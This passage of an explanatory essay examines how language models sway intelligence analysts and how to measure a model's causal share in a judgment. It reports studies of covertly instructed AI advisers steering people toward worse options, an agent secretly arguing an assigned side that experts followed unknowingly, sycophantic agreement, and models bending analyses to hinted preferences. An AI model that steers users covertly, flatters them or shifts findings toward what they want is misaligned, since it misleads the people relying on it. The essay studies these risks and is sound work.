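If this analyst switches on 18 of the 30 questions and holds firm on 6 of the 10, both rates are 0.6. The analyst ends up with 50 + 18 + 6 = 74 right answers, compared with 60 alone, but the model alone would have had 80. To beat the model, the analyst has to correct it more often than they wrongly overrule it:

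10 × self-reliance > 30 × (1 − AI reliance)

An analyst with a self-reliance of 0.6 would have to accept more than 80 percent of the useful advice. As the model gets better relative to the analyst, the analyst has fewer chances to improve on its answers and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The main review of experiments on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

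Their search ended in June 2023, so few of the experiments used today's kind of language model. But in the later trials with physicians, Colorado officials and Ming's forecasters, people with a model also didn't clearly beat whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so there will be more questions on which an analyst and a model together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Secret reporting could change that, because an analyst who has read an intercept that the model was not given has a good reason to overrule the model. These trials gave people little information that the model lacked.

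### When a coin decides the advice

Both rates can be calculated only when there is a right answer, and many of an analyst's choices don't have one. For example, an analyst may have to decide whether the strait counts as closed if the navy stops only some countries' ships, or whether to compare this crisis with earlier ones in the same strait or with blockades elsewhere. Researchers can still measure a model's influence on such choices by randomising which option it recommends. If analysts choose an option more often when the model recommends it than when the model recommends the alternative, the recommendation caused the difference.

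Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that combined this approach with ratings before and after the advice. The 233 participants faced decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, each with one option designed to be best and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral, another had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and a third had those instructions plus established influence tactics. With the two advisers that had hidden instructions, the odds that people preferred the worse option were about five to eight times as high. In the financial scenarios, 87 and 79 percent of these advisers' users still called them helpful. The deliberately bad adviser in the 2023 forecasting trial had improved people's forecasts, perhaps because their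 own guesses were so wild, but the participants in this experiment had less to gain from a bad suggestion. An agency that asks analysts whether they find a model helpful would miss this kind of harm.

Most advice, however, has no hidden aim. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested honest advice on professionals in *Who's Aligned to Whom*. They were testing the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

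Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude. The board of a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend or end a subsidised advice service for its members. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but hadn't defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the specialists had to make, each with two defensible options.

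| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | How enrolled farms changed, against how the others changed | Enrolled farms against the others, after statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
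| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each person and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the specialists suspected that the agent had been assigned a position. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that each of the first four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points.

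On those four choices, the specialists went with the agent's side 86 percent of the time. It is easy to misread this figure, because they would have matched a coin flip half the time anyway. Suppose a share f of choices would have followed the coin whichever way it fell, and the rest would have been the same regardless:

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86

f = 0.72

That matches the effect of 72 percentage points that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If the specialists would have chosen between the same two options without the agent, the agent changed roughly 36 percent of their choices, because in about half of the 72 percent, the coin would have landed on the option the person preferred anyway. That is still a very large effect for advice supported only by a well-made argument.

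The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned side shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the way the agent leaned on the other four decisions was enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it. An agency that compared only analysts' conclusions with the model's would miss much of this influence.

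### Persuasion, or going along

Many of the specialists may have had no opinion to change. The agent stated its side first on 77 percent of decisions, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and on 39 percent the specialist neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When specialists had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to recording a first estimate before giving advice, but it rests on about 46 of the 200 decisions if the specialist spoke first on the remaining 23 percent.

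When the specialists explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who repeated an argument may have found it convincing, or they may have gone along with the agent and then needed a justification. The experiment doesn't show which. In either case, an agency that relies on analysts to report a model's influence is likely to underestimate it.

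Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the agent may have prevented actual mistakes. IT之家's Chinese report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6 percent of analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it, and a median time of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But the comparison group was 11 people, so 55 percent is six of them. All 11 had chosen to work without AI and may have differed from the others in many ways. If the benefit is real, the same tool made the analysis more competent and more dependent on the tool's preferences.

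*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a less favourable result from 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but completed less of it. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more. In Anthropic's experiment, neither experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

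The experiment also has limits that matter for intelligence work. It used one task with invented data, and the specialists knew the method but not the subject, unlike an analyst who has covered a strait for ten years. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They had also told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might do so less forcefully.

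### Anchoring before and after language models

The first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it, even when it carries no information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the prices influenced their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely insisted that they had judged the property on its features.

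In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then among the best models, to look for anchoring among policy experts. Four experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics covered. The two who saw a list by GPT-4 mostly trimmed and merged its entries and agreed on 12 topics, while the two without it agreed on 27. All four then settled on a list of 20 topics. Five of these, including policing and surveillance, were entirely absent from GPT-4's list.

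In the second stage, each expert labelled the paragraphs of one interview with GPT-4's labels in view and those of another without them. They worked more than twice as fast with the labels, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. The table shows how well GPT-4's labels matched the experts'.

| GPT-4's labels compared with those of | Share of GPT-4's labels that the expert also chose | Share of the expert's labels that GPT-4 also chose |
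|---|---|---|
| Experts who had not seen them | 44% | 58% |
| Experts who had seen them | 71% | 80% |

Some of the extra agreement may be an improvement, because experts could have noticed topics in the labels that they had overlooked. With four experts, four interviews and no independent answer key, Choi and colleagues could not separate this from anchoring. But the table shows a clear risk for anyone who evaluates a model, since GPT-4 would look far more accurate if it were scored against labels from experts who had seen its suggestions than against labels from experts working alone.

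### Influence before the first estimate

The weight on advice measures only changes made after the analyst records a first estimate, and by then a model may already have selected what the analyst read. Suppose ten equally reliable and independent reports bear on whether the strait will close. Five double the odds of closure and five halve them, so an analyst who started at 50 percent and read all ten would finish at 50 percent. If a model summarises only four, three of which point to closure, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4 to 1, and the analyst records a first estimate of 80 percent. When asked for its own estimate, the model uses the same four reports and also gives 80 percent, so the analyst sees no reason to change. The before-and-after comparison shows no movement, even though the model has moved the judgment by 30 points.

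To detect this, researchers would have to randomly assign some analysts the model's four reports and others the whole file or a different four. The trial with German soldiers can't isolate this effect because its tool combined summaries with AI search.

A model can also determine which question the analysis answers. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines programs that language models wrote to predict, for example, which children a welfare agency should investigate. The agency needs to know how much danger a child would face if nobody stepped in. But some of its records show what happened after families received help, so a program that learns from all the records will rate children as safe when the help protected them. One solution is to train the program only on cases in which the agency took no action.

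None of the six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August 2026 did this, or anything equivalent, for child welfare without guidance. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23 percent of their answers. In another 57 percent, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't fix it. When given a simple description of how past decisions had affected outcomes, the newer models almost always got it right.

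Estimates about the strait have the same problem. If officials sent escorts in past crises and the escorts prevented closures, a model that counts past closures will underestimate the danger of sending none. An analyst who receives that low figure may weigh it carefully against other evidence without noticing that it reflects crises in which officials sent escorts.

### When the analyst's view comes back as advice

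An analyst can also influence a model's answer, which then influences the analyst. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) describes a study that tested five models with and without information about the user, drawing on two weeks of interactions from 38 people. Models often agreed more when they had that information. A condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase in three of the five models. One model showed no significant change.

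If an analyst already leans towards closure, such a model would confirm that view with apparently independent reasoning. The analyst's and the model's estimates would be close together, so the weight on advice would be unstable or undefined, but the analyst's confidence could rise a lot.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a hint about the desired result can skew a model's analysis, even when the user states no opinion. They created data on medical prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and built in the true effect of the mergers. Fourteen models then analysed the same data, given either a neutral request or one with cues about which result would be welcome. Allen and Peterson define "intelligence" as the ability to reach the correct conclusion under the neutral request, and "integrity" as sticking to that conclusion when only the framing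 changes.

The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure. Allen and Peterson suggest this may be because a model that can analyse the data in more legitimate ways also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants, and may be better at inferring what that answer is. One could equally have expected a better model to recognise an irrelevant hint and ignore it. The experiment dates from February 2026, so it can't show whether the strongest current models have the same weakness. It also tested models without people. An analyst might notice the slant, or might have slanted the request because a minister was hoping for a particular answer.

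An agency can easily check whether a request's wording changes the model's answer. It can send the model the same file twice, once with a request that hints at a firm conclusion and once with a request that hints at caution, and compare the answers. A difference would come from the wording or from chance, and repeating each request several times would show which.

Chance can affect the answer an analyst gets from a model. Allen and Peterson describe a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data on football referees, and their estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89, a slightly negative relationship, to 2.93, a strong positive one. Zhang and Coston summarise a similar experiment by Bertran and colleagues, in which AI agents given the same data and hypothesis reached different and sometimes opposite conclusions. Changing the model, or telling it to play a more sceptical analyst,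 shifted the results, and the differences remained among analyses that had passed an audit of their methods. An analyst who asks an agent once sees a single, confidently stated answer and may not know that another run would have supported the opposite view.

### Analysts who share a model

If agents' answers vary this much, analysts who consult separate copies of a model might at least make different mistakes, depending on the task. In a check on Anthropic's farming exercise, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, KIberblick reports. In the experiment, coin flips determined which side each agent argued for. In ordinary use, without those coin flips, nearly every specialist would have heard the case for the same choices.

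Copies of a model can give the same answer even when they try not to. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, forty copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all forty picked 37. When asked for a number that few of the others would choose, 18 picked 60, because they had all derived it from the same identifier in their surroundings. Analysis is a different task from picking numbers, but copies that start from the same file and the same habits could converge on a mistake in much the same way.

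Shared errors are most damaging when one person's work is supposed to check another's. Suppose an analyst working alone reaches a wrong judgment in 20 of 100 reports, and a reviewer overlooks 30 percent of those errors, so 6 wrong reports go out. If both use the same good model, the analyst is wrong in only 10 reports, but the model tends to repeat to the reviewer the reasoning behind each error. The reviewer then overlooks 80 percent of the errors, so 8 wrong reports go out even though the analyst is more accurate.

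According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that a false consensus could form if many teams use one model with the same default preferences. They suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The second suggestion could backfire with a sycophantic model, which would fit its answer to the analyst's view. Recording that first view where the model can't read it would be safer. Reviewers could use a different model from the analyst's, but an agency should test whether the two make different mistakes, since models from separate companies may share much of their training text.

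### How much of Pfaff's warning has evidence behind it

Pfaff predicted several of these effects in the CIA journal article where she warned of a "quiet cognitive coup." Her main claim is that generative AI influences analysts before the analysis begins. The farming experiment gives this some support, since a coin flip could determine what the specialists measured and whom they counted. But the agent in that experiment argued its case openly, about options the researchers had chosen in advance. None of these studies tested whether a model changes which hypotheses an intelligence analyst thinks of, or what happens when the model leaves out evidence.

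Pfaff also expects analysts to give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and to accept it uncritically when they are short of time. Experts clearly follow well-argued advice, but Herdağdelen and colleagues did not vary the agent's tone or the deadline, so they did not test these predictions. Researchers can establish how much weight is too much only for questions with known answers.

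Two findings indirectly support her concern that AI will push analysts towards the same mainstream interpretations: the unguided agent's repeated choices and the short list of topics that Choi's experts agreed on after seeing GPT-4's list. She also predicts that junior analysts will learn less because they will spend less time arguing with their mentors. None of the experiments here lasted long enough to test that, and the longer trials with patent lawyers and consultants gave mixed evidence about what people retain when they no longer have the model.

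She recommends that agencies require a clear separation between the AI's contribution and the analyst's, but this looks harder to carry out than she suggests. Most of the specialists in the farming experiment could recall their decisions accurately, but when they explained them, few mentioned the agent whose arguments they were repeating.

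## Estimating the model's part in a single judgment

Pfaff's recommendation that analysts separate the AI's contribution from their own is hard to follow even with a good trial. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group of analysts a language model. Of those with it, 60 percent judge that a hostile state is likely to close a strait, compared with 45 percent of those without it. The average treatment effect is 15 percentage points. But if a minister acted on a report by one analyst who had the model, the trial doesn't show whether the model changed that analyst's judgment or the analyst would have written the same thing without it.

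### The but-for test

Courts often have to decide whether one act caused one harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts mainly use the but-for test, in which they consider whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Applied to the report, the test is whether the analyst would have judged closure likely without the model.

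The test fails when any one of several sources would have been enough. Suppose the analyst reads the model's answer, a satellite photograph of minelayers leaving port, and a cable from an allied embassy, and any one of them would have been convincing. Without the model's answer, the photograph or the cable would still have convinced the analyst, so the test doesn't count the answer as a cause. It rules out the photograph and the cable for the same reason, which leaves no cause even though something convinced the analyst.

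The test also fails when one source convinces the analyst before they see the other. If the analyst accepts the model's answer and leaves the photograph unopened, the model's answer alone convinced them. But without it the analyst would have opened the photograph and reached the same judgment, so by this test the model again made no difference.

Courts depart from the test in both situations. They hold two culpable people liable if each did enough to cause the harm, and if one person's sufficient act pre-empted another's, they hold only the first person liable. But if two people each failed to do something and either failure was enough to cause the harm, courts usually hold neither liable. An agency shouldn't copy that rule. If a model leaves an intercept out of its summary and the analyst never reads the summary, either omission is enough to keep the intercept out of the report, and the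 agency needs to fix both.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Even when one source was decisive, nobody can observe what the analyst would have written without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much a trial can reveal about the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that an analyst who judged closure likely with the model would not have done so without it.

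Every analyst belongs to one of four types, but the trial shows only the totals of 60 and 45 percent. The table gives two extreme ways to divide 100 analysts among the types, both consistent with those totals.

| When the analyst judges closure likely | Fewest who need the model | Most who need the model |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the model | 45 | 5 |
| Only with the model | 15 | 55 |
| Only without the model | 0 | 40 |
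| Never | 40 | 0 |
| Total with the model | 60 | 60 |
| Total without the model | 45 | 45 |

Of the 60 who judge closure likely with the model, between 15 and 55 needed it. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 15/60 = 0.25 and 55/60 ≈ 0.92. In general, if p₁ is the share who reach the judgment with the model and p₀ the share who reach it without,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

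Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are as narrow as the two percentages allow, so a larger trial would measure the percentages more precisely but would not close the gap between the bounds.

Closing it requires the further assumption that the model never turns anyone away from the judgment. Then nobody belongs to the third type, and the probability is exactly 0.25. This assumption is hard to believe for access to a model in general, because a model that lists the evidence against a draft will sometimes change the analyst's mind. It is more plausible for a specific answer. Few analysts who would have judged closure likely will decide against it because a model's answer agrees with them.

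American courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of an illness before they treat it as more likely than not to have caused a particular case. The reason is that the lower bound passes 0.5 only when p₁ is more than twice p₀. In the trial, the model raised the share from 45 to 60 percent, a ratio of 1.33. That doesn't show that the model was probably unnecessary, because the upper bound is 0.92.

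The calculation also treats the percentages as exact. With 100 analysts in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point difference is about 1 to 29 points, so the true lower bound could be close to zero.

The result also depends on the alternative the model's advice is compared with. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' farming experiment, a coin flip decided which option an AI agent argued for, and specialists chose that option 86 percent of the time. If the agent was equally persuasive for both options, 86 percent of specialists chose an option when the agent argued for it and 14 percent when it argued for the other. For a specialist who chose the agent's option, the probability that they would have chosen differently had it argued the opposite is therefore at least (0.86 − 0.14) / 0.86 ≈ 0.84. If half of the specialists who would have switched would have made the same choice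 without an agent, the probability compared with having no agent would be about half that, 0.42.

### Analysts who choose to use the model

The formula assumes random assignment, but in ordinary work analysts decide for themselves whether to open the model.

Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who didn't. From these figures alone, the lower bound is (16 − 14) / 16 = 0.125. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

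An agency can combine a trial with its usage logs in the same way. Suppose 50 of 100 analysts choose to use the model, and 35 of them judge closure likely, along with 15 of the 50 who don't use it. The trial implies that 45 of the 100 would have reached the judgment if nobody had used the model. The non-users account for 15 of those, so the other 30 are users. Since 35 users reached the judgment, at least 5 of them needed the model. At most 20 needed it, because only 20 of the 50 users would not have reached the judgment alone. The probability that a user who reached the judgment needed the model is therefore between 5/35 ≈ 0.14 and 20/35 ≈ 0.57, a much narrower range than the trial alone gives. The logs narrow the range only because the trial has shown what the same population would do without the model.

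Information about the analyst can narrow the bounds further. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) studies bounds calculated separately for groups of people who share known traits. In the invented example below, half the analysts specialise in the region.

| Analysts | Judge closure likely with the model | Without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional specialists | 90% | 85% | 0.06 to 0.17 |
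| Others | 30% | 5% | 0.83 to 1 |
| Everyone, ignoring specialism | 60% | 45% | 0.25 to 0.92 |

The model was probably unnecessary if a specialist wrote the report and probably necessary if anyone else did, though the overall trial result is the same either way. Dividing people into groups may help less in practice. *Bottleneck strata* cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients in which it lowered the upper limit on the share whose outcome depended on the factor under study from 0.237 to 0.168. Researchers also have to group analysts by traits the model can't have changed, such as years spent on the region, not by their confidence after reading its answer.

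### Actual causation

None of these bounds help with the analyst who had three convincing sources. Even if we knew for certain what the analyst would have done without the model, we would find that the model wasn't necessary.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, in *Causes and Explanations*. An investigator first lists the relevant facts and writes rules for how each depends on the others. One rule might be that the analyst judges closure likely after reading any of the three sources. The model's answer is then a cause of the judgment if three conditions hold:

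- The analyst received the answer and made the judgment.
- With certain other facts held fixed, the judgment would not have followed without the answer.
- The proposed cause includes nothing superfluous, such as the answer together with the colour of the analyst's screen.

The second condition is a but-for test with some of the circumstances held fixed. This test is easy to apply to the unopened photograph. The investigator holds fixed the fact that the analyst never opened it, then removes the model. Without the model, nothing convinces the analyst, so the model was a cause. The photograph was not a cause, because the analyst never saw it and removing it changes nothing.

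When the analyst has read all three sources, the answer depends on which facts the investigator may hold fixed. The original account lets the investigator hold facts at values they didn't actually have. The investigator can suppose that the photograph and cable never arrived, and the judgment then depends on the model, which makes the model a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the investigator to hold facts fixed only at their actual values. The analyst did read the photograph and the cable, so under this version the model alone is not a cause. The three sources together are the cause, and the model is one part of it.

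The revised version distinguishes this case from one in which the analyst needed all three sources. In the second case, removing any one source would have changed the judgment, so each is a cause by itself. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he judges definitions by how well they handle examples.

Legal scholars have proposed a different fix, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice. The model passes this test because its answer was enough without the photograph or the cable. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "suffice". In his example, a woman drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison works. Poisoning her tea and her drinking it seem sufficient for her death, yet the poison didn't kill her. An unopened photograph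 raises the same problem.

Halpern and Pearl's account avoids this by requiring the investigator to write down the rules, but it doesn't establish which rules are correct. Two people can agree on the definition and disagree about whether the photograph alone would have convinced the analyst. They can also disagree about what the judgment was. If the analyst judged only that closure is "likely", three sources may each have been enough. If the analyst judged that closure is likely within three weeks, and only the model gave a date, the model passes the ordinary but-for test.

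### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation gives a yes or no, although a model that was one of three convincing sources seems to matter less than one that was the only source. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the judgment depended on the model. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In their election example, each winning voter in a 6–5 vote could have changed the result, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

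| What it took to convince the analyst | k | The model's degree |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, with no other source | 0 | 1 |
| The model's answer and the photograph together | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the model's answer, photograph and cable | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the three | 2 | 1/3 |

The 1/3 applies only if the sources are independent. If the embassy took its information from the model's summary, and the photograph seemed alarming only because the model had labelled the ships as minelayers, then removing the model would remove all three reasons. The model's degree would then be 1, even though the file appears to contain other support.

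The degree is not a probability or a share of the credit. In the 6–5 election, the degrees of the six voters on the winning side add up to 6, whereas Shapley values always add up to the total being divided. A fourth convincing source would lower the model's degree to 1/4, even if the analyst used the model in the same way. The formula also counts a weak source and a strong one equally, as long as each was enough on its own. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and suggests weighting the changes or making the degree fall faster as k grows.

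Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they knew before acting. A manager who gives analysts the model might think there is a 50 percent chance that it will be the only convincing source and a 50 percent chance that two others will each be enough as well. If the judgment turns out to be a mistake, the manager's degree of blame for it is

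0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3

A court might instead use what the manager should have known. Even then, the definition leaves out the manager's intentions and the alternatives, both of which matter morally. If analysts without the model would have missed twice as many threats, giving them the model may have been the right decision.

### Responsibility as a ratio of entropies

The methods so far start with the model and ask what would have happened without it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the person's contribution instead. They use entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. A yes-or-no judgment that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. If X is the analyst's judgment and Y is the model's output,

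human responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the judgment, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once someone knows the model's output. The ratio H(X | Y)/H(X) is 0 if the output completely predicts the judgment and 1 if it doesn't help to predict it at all.

Suppose that over 100 questions, the model answers "likely" 50 times and "unlikely" 50 times, and the analyst agrees with it on 90 percent of each. The analyst then also says "likely" half the time, so H(X) = 1, and

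H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The analyst's responsibility is 0.47 when they agree with the model 90 percent of the time, and would be 0.72 if they agreed 80 percent of the time. These values are higher than the rates of disagreement because the ratio measures a share of the uncertainty, not a share of the judgments.

Douer and Meyer used the measure to question policies that require a human in the loop. In their example of a weapon system, the operator had the final say. But once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator had little reason to overrule it, and the operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent.

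The measure needs many decisions made under stable conditions. If a company updates the model halfway through the 100 questions, or the analyst learns when to distrust it, the ratio mixes two working relationships. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the measure can't be calculated for a single past event. For that, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) compares the judgment based on all the information with two others, one based only on what the person found and one based only on what the system provided. The closer the judgment based on all the information is to the one based only on the system's, the lower the human share.

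If an analyst's own evidence supports 40 percent, the model's evidence supports 70 percent and all the evidence together supports 55 percent, the analyst's share is 0.51. But this calculation assumes people combine information perfectly, and it requires knowing the 40 percent figure, which few agencies record. Douer and Meyer also propose a separate score for how reasonable the chosen action was given everything the person knew.

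### Why dependence is neither cause nor blame

A more basic objection to the entropy ratio is that an analyst and a model can agree without influencing each other. Suppose an agency runs the model but never shows the analyst its answers. Both read the same files and agree on 90 percent of questions because the evidence is usually clear. The formula gives the analyst a responsibility of 0.47, but it should be 1 because the model had no influence.

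The 2012 paper *Quantifying causal influences* treats mutual information, the quantity behind Douer and Meyer's ratio, as a reasonable measure of causal strength when all the dependence between two things comes from one influencing the other. The measure is misleading if some of the dependence comes from a common cause, such as a clear photograph.

Randomising the model's advice, as in the farming experiment, removes this problem, because nothing in the data can then have caused both the agent's position and the specialists' choices. If the 86 percent agreement was the same for both options, the specialists' share by this formula is about 0.58. This is more than half even though 72 percent of their choices followed the coin, again because the ratio measures uncertainty. The remaining 28 percent were hard to predict from the agent's position, and entropy gives a lot of weight to unpredictable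 choices.

Even a correct measure of influence wouldn't settle who is to blame. An analyst who copies every answer without reading it has a responsibility of 0 by this formula. If an agency used that number to assign blame, analysts could protect themselves by checking less. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a person's role, and a careless analyst can fail in those duties while contributing almost nothing to the result.

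Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) try to connect the two in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. In the system they study, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They call a mistake inevitable if a person deciding alone would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. They hold the AI and the designers of the flagging rule responsible for avoidable mistakes. For inevitable mistakes, they hold the person responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designers responsible if it didn't. In that last case they deliberately assign blame without a causal effect on the outcome, because they want to reward a system for asking for help.

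Ordinary people separate cause and blame as well. In the experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave an AI an average causal rating of 73 and the human 60, but their average blame ratings were much closer, at 65 and 62.

### Rerunning the model, repeating the analysis and asking the analyst

An agency investigating one report can start with the model, because the model can be rerun. Investigators run it many times on the original file, then many times with one input removed. Suppose it rates closure as likely in 80 of 100 runs with the full file, but in only 30 of 100 without the shipping records. The records raise the frequency of that answer by 50 percentage points. Because only the records and chance differ between the two sets of runs, Tian and Pearl's bounds apply. For a run with the full file that rated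 closure as likely, the probability that the records were necessary lies between 50/80 ≈ 0.63 and 70/80 ≈ 0.88.

The reruns estimate how much the records affect the model's answer. They don't measure the model's effect on the analyst, and would give the same result if the analyst had ignored the answer. They also require the same model version, instructions and search results as the original run. A long conversation is harder to repeat because the analyst chose each question after reading the previous answer. If the first answer changes, nobody knows what the analyst would have asked next.

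Removing one input at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If two reports contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both can look irrelevant. Investigators can remove inputs in combination, but ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. They can reduce that number by first grouping documents that repeat each other.

An agency can estimate the model's effect on people by giving the same file to separate analysts who work without the model. If 4 of 10 judge closure likely, the best estimate is that 40 percent of such analysts would do so unaided, but with only ten people the 95 percent interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent. A second group working with the model would provide the other percentage used in Tian and Pearl's formula.

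The new analysts must not know the original judgment, the model's answer or what happened later. They also need everything that was available at the time, including documents that the model ranked low or left out of its summary. Otherwise, the model's selection will influence their judgment too. Even a perfect repeat only estimates what similar people would have done, not what this analyst would have done, and there may be no similar people if the analyst is the agency's only specialist on that navy.

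Asking the analyst is the only one of these methods that studies the person who made the judgment. But analysts report only the influence they noticed and are willing to admit. For example, the specialists in the farming experiment seldom mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated.

People can judge their own contribution better on simpler tasks. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), participants classified items with an automated system's help and then rated their own contribution. The paper's theoretical model made predictions that correlated strongly with both the measured contributions and the participants' ratings. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and relied too little on a much better system, taking on more responsibility than they should have. Participants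 made many similar decisions, and the system gave them a simple classification each time. A language model also gives reasons, which an analyst can absorb and later remember as their own.

An analyst can't isolate the model's effect on a judgment by repeating the task without it, because they will remember its answer. An analyst who has read in that answer that shipping insurers are leaving the strait will notice insurance reports they might otherwise have skipped, even after deleting the model's text. They can try to estimate what they would have thought without the model, but they would already know its answer when they did so. Waiting a year might weaken the memory, but by then the analyst will know whether the strait closed.

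If an analyst records a probability before opening the model, investigators can use it as the initial estimate when they calculate the weight on advice. But that probability may differ from the one the analyst would have settled on without the model, because analysts also change their minds without advice.

### One assessment under every method

In this last invented example, an analyst puts the chance that the strait will close at 40 percent. That afternoon, the model gives 70 percent, based mainly on shipping records, and the analyst also receives the photograph and the cable. The analyst settles on 60 percent, which is written as "likely" in the finished report. The strait stays open, and investigators ask whether the model caused the mistake. The analyst says that any one of the three sources would have been enough, and that the photograph mattered most.

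The inquiry gives the file to 40 other analysts and randomly chooses 20 of them to use the model. Twelve of those 20 judge closure likely, compared with nine of the 20 who work without the model. The inquiry also finds that the original analyst agreed with the model on 90 of 100 earlier questions, with the even split described above.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| But-for test, using the analyst's account | The model made no difference |
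| Independent re-analysis | 45 percent reach the judgment without the model |
| Probability of necessity | 0.25 to 0.92 |
| Actual causation | The model was a cause in the original version, and part of a cause in the revised one |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 |
| Entropy ratio | The analyst's usual share is 0.47 |
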